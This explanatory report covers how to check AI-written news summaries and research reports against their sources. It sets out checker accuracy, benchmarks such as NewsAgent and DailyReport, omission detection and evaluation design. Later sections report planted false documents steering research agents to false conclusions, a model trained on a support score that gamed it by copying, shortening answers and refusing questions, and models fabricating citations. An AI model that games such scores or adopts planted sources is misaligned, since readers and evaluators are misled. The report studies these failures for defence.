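**It helps to check attribution and certainty separately.** The claim about the new mill passes a simple name check because Ruth Bell's name is in the release. But Dana Cole made the remark, and she said the mill "could" open in March, not that it will. A judge who concentrates on the mill and the month may miss both changes. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a checklist that includes a question about whether the summary overstates a conclusion by dropping words such as "may".

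When Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite scientific findings, four of the models made 50 to 75 percent of the tentative findings sound more certain.

The checker now reads from the source to the summary, going through the release sentence by sentence and asking whether the summary covers each one and whether leaving it out changes the meaning. The summary can omit Bell's thanks to the staff, but it needs to mention the warehouse sale because, excluding the sale, profit fell 8 percent, from $50 million to $46 million.

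| Claim in the summary | Result | Step that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Net income was $56 million | Supported, but misleading without the warehouse sale | Reading from source to summary |
| Profit rose 12 percent | Supported, but misleading without the warehouse sale | Reading from source to summary |
| Higher flour prices caused the rise | Not in the release | Evidence search, confirmed by the entailment test |
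| Revenue was $398 million | Last year's figure | Number rule, if it also compares the period |
| The dividend is due on 25 September | Wrong date | Date rule |
| Ruth Bell said a new mill will open in March | Wrong speaker and too certain | Attribution and certainty check |

### From question answering to decision models

FactCC, published in 2020, automated the entailment step with a model trained to classify a summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. Other early checkers used general entailment models, which had been trained on texts much shorter than news articles. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes how SummaC, from 2022, reduced this mismatch by comparing texts sentence by sentence.

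Another approach, used by QAGS and FEQA, was to generate questions from the summary and compare the answers found in the summary with those found in the source. For Harrow Mills, such a program might ask when shareholders will receive the dividend. It would get "25 September" from the summary and "15 September" from the release. The mismatch shows exactly where the error is, but the program has to write a good question, answer it correctly twice and recognize when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. It also wouldn't find the warehouse sale, because the questions come from the summary.

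General language models then made these specialized methods less necessary. An operator can give a model judge the source and the claim and ask whether the source supports the claim. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that MiniCheck, a small model trained on synthetic examples, matched GPT-4 at this task in 2024.

In 2026 several companies released decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers and give a probability for each, without writing any text. They are very cheap. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) puts the cost of checking 1,000 claims at about 5 cents with a decision model called Jev and $8.93 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

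### How accurate are the checkers?

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks checkers on 11 collections of claims. Each claim comes with a document and a human label for whether the document supports it. The ranking uses balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims approved + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

A checker that approves everything scores 50 percent, even if nearly all the claims are supported.

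The best scores are just under 80 percent. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51 percent for their system, GauntletScore, on 29,320 claims, and 79.45 percent for the best system on the leaderboard in mid-November 2026. The difference is far smaller than the margin of error of about one point either way.

GauntletScore combines two decision models with a general language model and counts evidence against a claim only when two of the three agree. It approved 81.9 percent of the supported claims and caught 77.2 percent of the unsupported ones. The two decision models on their own approved 88 to 89 percent of the supported claims but caught only about 66 percent of the unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. They keep the tool's code private but released its verdicts, so anyone can recompute the score.

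The results are worse for news. One of the 11 collections contains summaries, several sentences long, of full-length news articles. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and the decision models caught 21 and 19. Hobbs and Hinson looked at 15 cases in this collection that GauntletScore got right and one of the decision models got wrong. Eight depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time, which is another reason to split a text before checking it.

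Two checkers with similar scores can make different mistakes. On a sample of 495 claims, Do Rosario and Atef found balanced accuracy of 73.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 73.3 percent for Jev. But Astra approved only 14.1 percent of the unsupported claims, compared with 23.2 percent for Jev. The paper's figures imply that Astra also rejected more of the supported claims, about 27 percent compared with 18 percent for Jev. A newsroom that mainly fears publishing an error would choose Astra, while one with little time to review false alarms might prefer Jev.

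Jev's score on the public leaderboard is 78.7 percent, more than five points higher than in this test. The sample had only 45 claims from each collection, so its results are rough. Giving Astra more room to reason raised its score by only 0.3 points. Both models disagreed with the human labels on 66 of the 495 claims, but some of those labels may be wrong.

### When the human label is wrong

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 claims from 14 collections, including all 11 on the leaderboard. They manually reviewed the 344 claims where at least one of four models disagreed with the human label and three model judges rated that model's reasoning as sound.

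The model was wrong on only 68 of them. The original label was wrong for 117, and another 159 were ambiguous, meaning that reasonable people could disagree. The wrong and ambiguous labels add up to 276, or about 16 percent of the 1,749 claims.

The ambiguity often came from how much the reader was expected to know. In one case, a claim was supported only if the reader knew that "the Red Devils" means Manchester United. In other cases it came from rounding, as when the document has 1,000.3 and the claim has 1,000.

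Checkers' scores changed a lot after Seo and colleagues corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous claims. They used macro F1, which averages a checker's performance on supported and unsupported claims. The score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck's rose less, from 73.4 to 81.2, and it dropped from second place to fifth among nine models. The highest score was 88.7, from o1 with nine worked examples in its instructions.

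These higher scores are somewhat inflated. The researchers reviewed only labels that a model had disputed, so any mistake that the models and the human annotators shared remains. A newsroom also can't remove ambiguous claims from its stories as easily as a researcher can remove them from a test. Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16 percent figure to the full collections, since they had already filtered out many unclear statements and balanced the labels.

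The corrections matter especially for news. They reduced the number of unsupported examples in the sample from the collection of news article summaries from 47 to 21. In the same collection, GauntletScore caught only 33 of 57 examples labeled unsupported. If many of those 57 labels are also wrong or doubtful, GauntletScore is better at checking news than this result suggests.

Atasoy and colleagues found similar problems in two other collections of news summaries. When GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the human label, two adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one collection and 55 of 63 in the other. The adjudicators were among the paper's authors and could see the models' explanations, which may have influenced them. Still, a checker that disagrees with a human label is not always wrong.

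### What the error rates mean in practice

Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 claims, 50 of which are unsupported. Its checker catches 80 percent of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of supported ones.

- Errors found: 0.80 × 50 = 40
- Errors missed: 50 − 40 = 10
- False alarms: 0.10 × 950 = 95

The editor receives 135 flags, and only 40 of them (30 percent) mark unsupported claims. Most of the flags are wrong, even though the checker judged 895 of the 1,000 claims correctly, because supported claims outnumber unsupported ones 19 to 1.

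The checker still saves a lot of work. Seo and colleagues' reviewers took about four minutes per claim. At that speed, reviewing the 135 flagged claims takes nine hours, while reviewing all 1,000 takes 67. The unflagged claims are also less likely to be unsupported than claims in the full set, since 10 of the 865, or 1.2 percent, are unsupported.

The next table applies the error rates from the two recent tests to the same 1,000 claims. The tests used different samples and averaged their results differently, so small differences between the rows mean little. Bad labels probably make all the measured checkers look worse than they are.

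| Checker | Tested by | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | – | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| One decision model used in GauntletScore | Hobbs and Hinson | 33 | 17 | 104 | 24% |
| GauntletScore | Hobbs and Hinson | 39 | 11 | 172 | 18% |
| Jev | Do Rosario and Atef | 38 | 12 | 173 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Do Rosario and Atef | 43 | 7 | 253 | 15% |

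Errors add up over a whole article, as they did in the *Washington Post*'s podcast scripts. If 2 percent of claims are unsupported and errors occur independently, the chance that a 20-claim article contains at least one is

1 − 0.98^20 = 33 percent.

The 2 percent figure is assumed but plausible. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 ranking by the AI company Vectara of how often models hallucinate when summarizing documents. The latest models from four leading American companies had rates from 6.5 to 19.2 percent. If those rates are the share of summaries containing a hallucination, and each summary makes about five claims, a 10 percent rate means that roughly 2 percent of claims are hallucinated.

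If an editor fixed every real error that the checker from the example flagged, 0.4 percent of claims would remain unsupported. The share of articles with an error would fall from 33 to about 8 percent. But the editor would also get about two false alarms per article, and might start ignoring the checker's warnings.

One way to reduce the work is to skip the claims that two checkers both confidently approve. This settled a fifth of the claims in GauntletScore's test, and the verdict was right for 98.7 percent of them. (About 78 percent of all the test claims were supported, so approving claims at random would have been right fairly often too.)

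Rules that compare numbers also make mistakes. In GauntletScore, the number rule rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones, so about four in five of its rejections were wrong. A rule-based program in *FinVerBench* (2026) missed 47 percent of the errors in financial statements, partly because real statements contain many items that its rules didn't cover. A mismatched number is a good reason to have an editor check the claim, but not to delete it automatically.

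### Finding what the summary left out

Software is much less advanced at finding omissions because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) explain in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, a missing fact leaves no words in the summary to inspect.

To find omissions in AI summaries of hospital records, *OmitEHR* (2026) first ranks the sentences in the record by how much they belong in a summary, using a ranking learned from summaries that clinicians wrote. It then looks for high-ranking sentences that the AI summary doesn't cover. The user chooses how many sentences it should consider, and a longer list catches more omissions but takes longer to review. A newsroom could try learning a similar ranking from its old earnings stories, which would show that reporters usually mention a large one-off gain.

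Karkehabadi and colleagues deal only with the second judgment. Their method changes one fact in the source and measures how much less likely a language model then finds the same summary:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

Here S is the summary, X is the original source, X′ is the source with the changed fact, and ℓ is the average log-probability the model gives each token (a word or part of a word) of the summary. Suppose the program changes the $10 million gain in the Harrow Mills release to $30 million. A summary that mentions the $10 million becomes less likely, so Δ is large, while the probability of a summary that never mentions the gain should hardly change.

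The researchers tested this method on 80 pairs of summaries, where one summary in each pair left out a chosen fact. They measured AUROC, the chance that the method gives a higher omission score to a summary with the omission than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. Using up to three different changes per fact, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on the model. The best existing method they tried scored 0.640.

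However, much of this seems to come from the wording of the source. With only one change per fact, the method scored between 0.713 and 0.779. When the researchers subtracted the effect of harmless rewording, the scores fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. The method also requires someone to choose the fact in advance, and an editor who already suspects that the warehouse sale is missing can search the summary for it instead.

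For now, a person should read the source of any story where an omission could do serious damage. A short standard checklist would help with earnings stories. It should cover whether a one-off gain or loss affected the profit, whether the company has restated last year's figures, and whether it announced layoffs. The last two items would have drawn attention to what was missing from the AP's stories on Telaria and Under Armour.

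### Letting software fix the errors

Once a checker has flagged a claim, software can delete it, replace it with source text, or have a model rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared these options on 7,926 claims, of which a checker had flagged 3,014. Deleting every flagged claim left 62 percent of the claims. Replacing some of them with source text left 72 percent, and letting a model rewrite them left 79 percent.

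Deletion is the safest option if the only aim is to remove errors, but in the 1,000-claim example it would remove 95 supported claims along with 40 unsupported ones. A news story could lose a fact it needs to be fair.

Rewriting keeps more of the text but can introduce new errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tracked individual claims in medical answers. Of 59 genuine errors that the checker flagged, the system fully corrected 38. In 15 other cases, the checker rejected a correct claim and the system rewrote it into an error. The final answers contained 49 errors, 17 of which (35 percent) came from the correction process.

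The system's own checker gave little sign of this, since it found nothing left to flag in more than 96 percent of the final answers. Counting successful corrections and new errors separately, as *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends, would have exposed the problem.

Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, tested automatic correction on 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained a small error such as a changed name or date. Two models compared each claim with the first 2,000 characters of the article, Wikipedia and web search results. If they found a contradiction, a third model rewrote the claim.

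Three people with graduate training in journalism or a related field then rated the original and corrected versions of 50 of the summaries, without knowing which was which. The average score for factual reliability was 3.72 out of 5 before correction and 4.08 after. Readability stayed about the same.

The automatic scores improved much less. The average entailment score of the 57 faulty summaries rose from 21 to 25 out of 100, while the faithful summaries scored 84. If a successful repair brings a summary up to 84, that rise equals repairing only about four of the 57. Xie and Ni confirm that the system left most summaries unchanged. When a different model did the rewriting, the system made no edits.

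This makes the human ratings hard to explain. An average rise of 0.36 across 50 summaries is 18 points in total. If the system had edited five of the 50, those five would have had to gain an average of 3.6 points each, on a scale where the maximum gain is four. The sample may have included unusually many edited summaries, or the raters may have given different scores to identical texts. Xie and Ni don't report how many of the 50 the system had edited, so the ratings are weak evidence that correction works.

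The system also mixes faithfulness with factual accuracy, because Wikipedia may support a true detail that isn't in the article. An editor who wants to know whether the summary matches the article should check it against the article alone.

### Which checks would have caught the documented failures?

The verdicts in the table below are the author's analysis of the published accounts, not test results. "Yes" means the check would probably have exposed the problem if someone had run it properly and acted on the result. Real checkers make mistakes, so a "yes" under entailment is far from a guarantee.

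Many of the "maybe" verdicts depend on how strict the newsroom is. An entailment test might accept an invented quotation that resembles the speaker's real views. A freshness check would have stopped the story about the 1925 earthquake only if it tested the date of the event as well as the date of the alert. CNET's explainer and the summer reading list apparently had no source to compare with, so a claim check would have helped only if the newsroom refused to publish claims without a source.

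Format, link and freshness checks would clearly have caught only one of the 15 problems, the missing mascots. Matching and entailment together would have caught six. Checking a second source would have caught 12, including most of the cases where the original source was wrong, but it takes the most work because someone usually has to find the source or phone the person.

| Failure | Format, link and freshness | Exact match of words, numbers, dates and names | Entailment, attribution and certainty | Reading for omissions | Second source |
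|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP: Netflix earnings compared with a forecast from before the stock split | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Los Angeles Times*: 1925 earthquake reported as new | Maybe | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Sacramento Bee*: earthquakes that never happened | Maybe | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Columbus Dispatch*: placeholders instead of mascots | Yes | No | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| AP: no mention of Under Armour's layoffs | No | No | No | Maybe | Yes |
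| CNET: $10,300 in "earnings" on a $10,000 deposit | No | No | Maybe | No | Yes |
| Bloomberg: wrong timing for tariffs | No | Maybe | Yes | No | Yes |
| Apple: false alert about Luigi Mangione | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Washington Post* podcasts: invented quotations | No | Yes | Maybe | No | Yes |
| *Washington Post* podcasts: a source's opinion presented as the paper's | No | No | Yes | No | No |
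| Politico: lobbying by the nonexistent Basket Weavers Guild | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Politico: overturning of Roe v. Wade described as a future possibility | Maybe | No | Maybe | No | Yes |
| Ars Technica and the *New York Times*: invented quotations | No | Yes | Maybe | No | Yes |
| *Chicago Sun-Times*: books that don't exist | Maybe | No | Maybe | No | Yes |
| *Der Spiegel*: scenes invented by a reporter | No | No | No | No | Maybe |

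## What should an evaluation of a summarizing agent measure?

Suppose a newsroom tests two research agents on the same documents about Harrow Mills. Someone who has read the documents lists ten facts that a fair report needs, including the warehouse sale. The first agent makes 20 claims, 18 of them supported, and covers nine of the ten facts. The second makes four claims, all supported, and covers three.

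An entailment test alone ranks the second agent higher, 100 percent to 90, although its report would be nearly useless. Multiplying support by coverage reverses the order, giving the first agent 81 percent and the second 30. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a study of small research agents on a laptop, uses this kind of score, weighting faithfulness by recall. An evaluator should also publish support and coverage separately, because an editor needs to know that the first agent made two unsupported claims.

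### Scoring claims and whole reports

An agent can also keep its citation precision high by citing few claims. If it makes 20 claims that need a citation and cites a page for only the five easiest, its precision can still be 100 percent. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes how to train a research agent, also scores claims that lack citations. A model judge gives each cited claim 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and gives 0 to any uncited claim that it decides needed a citation. The agent in the example would score at most 25 percent.

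*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a claim too vague to check escapes the usual factuality metrics, just as an omitted one does. *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a test called NewsAgent, contains a small example. A BBC story about the footballer Kirsty Maclean mentioned her 10 caps, or appearances for Scotland, while an AI version credited her with "multiple caps". That is true and would pass any entailment test. But if the evaluation also checks for a list of expected facts, and the number is on the list, the vaguer version earns no credit for it.

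Errors also differ in the harm they do. A wrong dividend date could cost a shareholder money, while a misspelled street name probably won't. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) set weights for missing content in *DailyReport* by asking the people who wrote each task how useful a report would be if it failed on one part and got everything else right. An evaluator could ask the same about errors, perhaps on the 1-to-7 scale from Maier's newspaper surveys. Because the weights are a matter of opinion, the evaluator should report the raw count beside the weighted one. An invented quotation or a false accusation should fail the report outright, because otherwise fifty correct but trivial claims could make up for it.

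These measurements all require the text the agent read, so the system should save each page as the agent received it and mark any point where the software cut it off. Judging claims against live pages is risky because the pages change, and the judge's performance can too. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used a model judge that looked up works on the web. Its lookups got worse during the study, and it began failing to confirm works that existed. A fixed collection of documents with a fixed search tool, as in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, makes scores repeatable. But it can't show how an agent copes with the junk in real search results, so some live tests are still necessary.

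The agent should also attach an evidence span to each claim, so that a judge has to read only a few lines. Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring this benefit as "audit effort", the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim. An agent that lists 19 pages for one death toll would rightly score badly on this measure.

An evaluation should report format, link and freshness checks separately. Onweller and colleagues warn that high scores for links and relevance can create "a false sense of trust". Averaging the scores makes this worse, because an agent with perfect format, links and freshness but only 48 percent support would average 87 percent.

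Somebody still has to judge the report as a whole, because a set of supported claims can mislead. A general score out of five isn't much use for this. *DeepSurvey* (2026) repeated an older test of AI-written literature surveys and found that both systems it compared got 5 out of 5 on everything. More specific questions work better. When Chien and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of news articles, it agreed with human readers 53 percent of the time if it gave a single verdict, and 72 percent if it first compared the articles on six qualities, such as objectivity and readability.

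### Five tests drawn from news failures

Ordinary questions seldom show how an agent handles problems with its material, so an evaluator has to create those problems. The table gives five ways to do this.

| Test | News failure | Set-up | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source withheld | *Berlingske*'s summary of an article its journalist hadn't supplied | Ask for a summary of a named article, but leave it out | Report that the article is missing and don't summarize it |
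| Invented organisation | Politico's Basket Weavers Guild | Ask what a nonexistent group is lobbying for | Report that there is no record of the group, and attribute no views to it |
| Source corrected after publication | The *New York Times*' false Poilievre quotation | Supply an article, then replace it with a corrected version | Use the corrected version and revise any report that relied on the old one |
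| Sources that disagree | Two AP stories on the same Netflix results, one reporting a miss and the other a beat | Supply both stories | Report the conflict, attribute each version, and explain the difference if the evidence allows |
| Old event, new timestamp | The 1925 earthquake | Supply a fresh alert about an old event | Give the date of the event and don't present it as news. If the dates conflict, ask an editor |

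Withholding one document out of five is worth testing as well as withholding the only one, because a missing document is easier to overlook when others are present. A newsroom should test the finished product with its real instructions and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

The evaluator must first check that the invented organisation doesn't exist. Naboulsi did this for questions about nonexistent legal cases and research papers. A program searched four databases for similar titles, and a second check rejected anything too close in meaning to a real work. In a trial, the second check rejected all 30 near-duplicates of real papers and three of six papers that were only related. Excess rejections are a nuisance, but they are better than making an agent look dishonest for finding something real.

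An evaluation that asks about invented groups also needs to ask about real but obscure ones. Otherwise an agent could pass by answering "no record" to everything. Naboulsi included both kinds in a set of 900 questions.

The wording of the question also affects fabrication. When Naboulsi asked for citations, fabrication rose sharply in models trained to follow instructions but fell in most of the base models, which had learned only to continue text. The difference between the two changes was 47.8 percentage points. The models were open, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and the test depended on what they had memorized, so the figure probably doesn't carry over to a leading agent with a search tool. But if a product always demands citations, evaluators should keep that demand switched on when they test it with the invented organisation.

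Testing how an agent handles a corrected source takes two stages, because an agent that has read only the old version can't know about the correction. The test should measure whether the system checks again later and changes the report. NewsAgent gives some reason to doubt that agents will make such changes. Its agents could search for material, insert it in a draft or remove it, but none of the five models ever removed anything. These models came out between July 2024 and April 2025, so newer ones may be better at revising their drafts.

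When sources disagree, the evaluator can list the conflicts beforehand and count how many the report mentions. Rasheed and colleagues call this share contradiction transparency. If the sources contain four conflicts and the report mentions one, it scores 25 percent. Evaluators shouldn't require the agent to treat conflicting sources equally. If a trade magazine misstates a figure from Harrow Mills' official filing, the agent should use the filing and perhaps note the magazine's mistake. Two sites that reprint the same agency story count as one source.

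The date of the old event needs a separate label. In NewsAgent, the search tool returns only material published before the date of the story the agent is writing. This stops the agent from looking up the answer, but it wouldn't prevent the earthquake error, because the alert was new even though the event was old.

Evaluators can also build new tests from the news every day. Chien and colleagues used articles published after the release of every model they tested, so no model could have memorized them.

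### What present benchmarks measure

NewsAgent and DailyReport are benchmarks, while Data2Story is a system that turns a dataset into an illustrated article. *Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) tested Data2Story against 18 published articles, using measures that other evaluators could use.

| Test | Do claims match their sources? | Are the sources reliable? | Is anything missing? |
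|---|---|---|---|
| NewsAgent | No separate score | Not measured | Compares the agent's evidence with the journalist's |
| DailyReport | Yes, in a side analysis | Yes, in a side analysis | Scores each part of the request |
| Data2Story | Yes | Not measured | Compares the agent's claims with the journalist's |

NewsAgent has 6,237 tasks based on BBC and AP stories. An agent gets a headline, a date and firsthand material such as quotations, and has to find the background itself. One score measures how closely the agent's choice of background matches the journalist's. The best model scored only 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Chien and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a measure of quality, since another journalist might also have chosen different background.

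Chien and colleagues rely on GPT-4's preferences to judge quality, and human-written articles did not get the highest win rates. The Maclean story suggests why those preferences call for care. The paper prints the AI version to show how an agent that adds more context can do well, but that version describes Maclean as "a talent capable of thriving in high-pressure environments", which isn't in the BBC's story. The system looks for a similar passage to support the rewritten text, but finding one may not be enough to establish a claim.

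DailyReport has 150 tasks drawn from topics people were discussing online, and it divides the tasks into smaller parts with separate criteria. Factuality was the weakest of the three main scores for 15 of the 17 systems. The best system, GPT-5.4 with search tools, scored 98 percent for following instructions and 84 percent for factuality. Its overall usefulness score was 2.89 out of 4, just below the level Han and colleagues call acceptable.

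The factuality score leaves out any part of the task that the agent didn't attempt. If an agent skips the hardest question, its instruction-following score drops but its factuality score may rise, so a reader has to look at both. Small differences in scores may also be noise. When Han and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times, Gemini's factuality score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

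The side analysis is the most useful part of DailyReport for judging faithfulness. It covers 14 of the 17 systems and scores the reliability of the cited sources separately from whether the claims match them. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research got 86 percent for matching but only 55 percent for reliability. An entailment test alone would have made that system look much better than it was.

Data2Story has an "Inspector" that links each part of the article to the line of code or web page behind it. A model from a different company checked these links and could trace 93 percent of the claims in the AI articles and 25 percent of those in the human ones. The comparison favored the AI articles, because the checker had the Inspector's full record for them but had to guess how the journalists had reached their figures. Lin and colleagues say that they measured traceability, not truth.

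Traceability also favours stories that can be told from the dataset. In an article about repair cafés, the human reporter drew on interviews to blame manufacturers for making products hard to fix. Data2Story could rank objects by how often people managed to repair them, but its dataset had no information on why products were hard to fix. Across the 18 pairs, its articles covered about half of the claims in the human versions.

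Ding and colleagues conclude in their August 2026 survey that no current benchmark audits the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to the reliability of the source. DailyReport comes close, but it excludes the last two steps from its main scores and doesn't require an evidence span.

### Inference, false sources and fallible judges

A judge that accepts only claims stated directly in the source would reject "Excluding a warehouse sale, Harrow Mills' profit fell 8 percent", because that sentence isn't in the press release. Yet it may be the most useful sentence about the company's results. People who object to strict support tests are right about this, and such a judge would push agents towards copying.

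The agent can solve this by showing its working. It can cite the $56 million profit, the $10 million gain and the previous year's $50 million, then give the calculation. The checker then checks each figure and repeats the arithmetic, much as Data2Story's checker reruns code. Some inferences, such as a prediction that millers face a difficult year, depend on judgement. An evaluator should score those separately, and the report should label them as analysis.

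False sources are a more serious problem because better support scores do not solve it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote convincing documents that supported false conclusions and inserted them into research agents' search results. They tested two open-source systems, each with three models, on 100 questions. No report adopted the false conclusion without these documents, but an average of 54.7 percent did when one was inserted. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, adopted the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports with one document and 54 percent with three.

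Timing had the largest effect on whether a false document succeeded. Documents introduced before the research began succeeded in 40.5 percent of cases. Those introduced just before the agent wrote its report, when it had little chance left to find contrary evidence, succeeded in 85.5 percent. Style had a smaller effect. Documents that looked like research papers succeeded 61 percent of the time, and social media posts 37.5 percent. A document's position in the search results made little difference.

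Telling the agents to verify evidence helped, as did having another agent check the finished report, but neither was enough. Without these defences, the false conclusion appeared in 60 to 76 percent of one open-source system's reports, depending on the model. With both, it appeared in 15 to 62 percent, and for one model the combination worked slightly worse than either defence alone. An evaluation should therefore include planted false pages, some of them late in the run. It should also score the choice of sources separately from whether those sources support the report's claims, because an agent can summarize a false page accurately.

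The same study has something to say about model judges, which people reasonably suspect of sharing the errors of the models they score. Five models had to agree that each document was misleading before Zhu and colleagues used it. Three of those five also powered the agents, which went on to adopt the false conclusions. So a model may recognize a problem when someone asks about it directly and still miss it while writing a long report. (The researchers revised or dropped documents that fooled any of the five, so this doesn't show how often the models would catch a false page in ordinary use.)

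That supports using model judges, within limits. The judge should come from a different company than the agent's model, which reduces the errors the two models share but won't remove them all. The evaluator can plant known errors in a set of reports and publish the percentage the judge catches. People should also check a random sample of the claims the judge approved, not only the ones it rejected.

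No newsroom will have people check every claim in every report, because it takes too long. Seo and colleagues' reviewers needed four minutes per claim, and at that rate a report with 100 claims takes almost seven hours. A more realistic plan is to have software check every claim and have a person spend an hour checking the five that could do the most harm, plus ten chosen at random.

Rasheed and colleagues argue that recording evidence during the research takes less work than reconstructing it later. In their example, an AI research system described a training method as more efficient although it used 23 percent more computation, and outside reviewers spent hours in the code and logs trying to work out why. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much work this saves in a newsroom or a similar setting.

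### When the score becomes a training reward

Developers may train a model on the same kind of score that evaluators publish. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. Any difference between the score and what readers want then matters a great deal.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained the model Qwen3.5-9B to increase the share of its sentences that the sources support. That share rose from 87.1 to 98.9 percent. But the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, the copied part of answers grew from 39 to 73 percent, and a separate score for correct answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

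The reason is that copied sentences are nearly always supported. In one set of answers with human labels, 12.2 percent of the sentences that models had written themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9 percent of the copied ones. If c is the share of sentences copied, from 0 to 1, then

supported share = 87.8 + 10.3 × c percent.

Increasing c from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the score from 89.9 to 96.0 percent, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

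The obvious fixes caused other problems. When Pham and colleagues penalized copying, the model declined to answer 64.5 percent of the questions. When they penalized it for moving too far from its original behaviour, copying stayed level, but refusals rose from 6 to 15 percent. Their own method rewards only sentences that the model wrote itself, that add something to the question, and that the sources support. In the median case, this cut the error rate of the model's own sentences by 38 percent and produced 46 percent more supported ones. Two model judges still rated the whole answers about the same as the untrained model's. A news version would also need an exception for direct quotations, which editors want copied.

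Rewarding the number of citations would be worse. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring program on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. The program scored the output of the instruction-trained models higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because they cited more, even though they also fabricated far more. Naboulsi acknowledges that this doesn't prove such rewards caused the fabrication, because the study didn't change the reward during training.

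Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to fix citations either. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared search agents trained this way with the models they started from and found no measurable improvement in how faithfully they cited. The training rewards did not depend on whether the agent had based its sentence on the passage it cited.

Another approach is to reward the research as well as the report. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent credit for each page that added new evidence towards the task's requirements, and none for evidence it already had. Compared with rewarding only the final report, this raised the score on logical requirements from 84.0 to 90.0, but the score on factual requirements only from 52.5 to 54.0. Rewarding better research therefore doesn't replace checking each claim.

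An evaluator who suspects that a developer has trained on a published score should keep some tests private and use a judge that wasn't used in the training. Evaluators should report length, copying and refusals next to the support score, since those were the first things to go wrong in the experiment with Qwen.

### After release

A test before launch covers only the questions the evaluator thought of, so somebody should check a random sample of real reports every week after launch. Complaints aren't a substitute, because in Maier's newspaper study only about one in ten of the people who found errors told the paper. The sample should include requests that the agent refused or answered in a single sentence. Otherwise, an agent that starts to refuse more often or say less will look more accurate.

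The sample has to be fairly large. If auditors check 300 independent claims and find none unsupported, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of unsupported claims is below 1 percent, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Checking 300 claims takes 20 hours at four minutes each. Errors in the same report often share a cause, so it is better to sample a few claims from each of many reports than 300 from three.

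Every correction should go in a log with the original claim, the saved source, the harm caused, and the time it took to fix. The log should also include the step where the error arose, if testing the agents separately can show it. The publisher then has to tell everyone who received the report, which for a personalized product requires a record of who got which version.

Before launch, the publisher also needs to state the error rate at which it will pause the product. Suppose it tolerates 2 percent of claims being unsupported and will pause if auditors find 11 or more unsupported claims in a weekly sample of 300 claims. If the true rate is 2 percent, the product will pause unnecessarily in about one week in 25. If the rate rises to 5 percent, the audit will lead to a pause in nearly nine weeks out of ten. A single invented quotation or false accusation should trigger an immediate review,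 whatever the count.

These numbers are illustrative, and a publisher of medical news might want a much lower limit. But it still needs a limit, and someone outside the product team should have the authority to enforce it. The *Washington Post* released its podcast after its own testers had failed most of the scripts. If the *Post* had agreed on a limit beforehand, the product team would have had to fix the scripts first or explain publicly why it was ignoring the limit.
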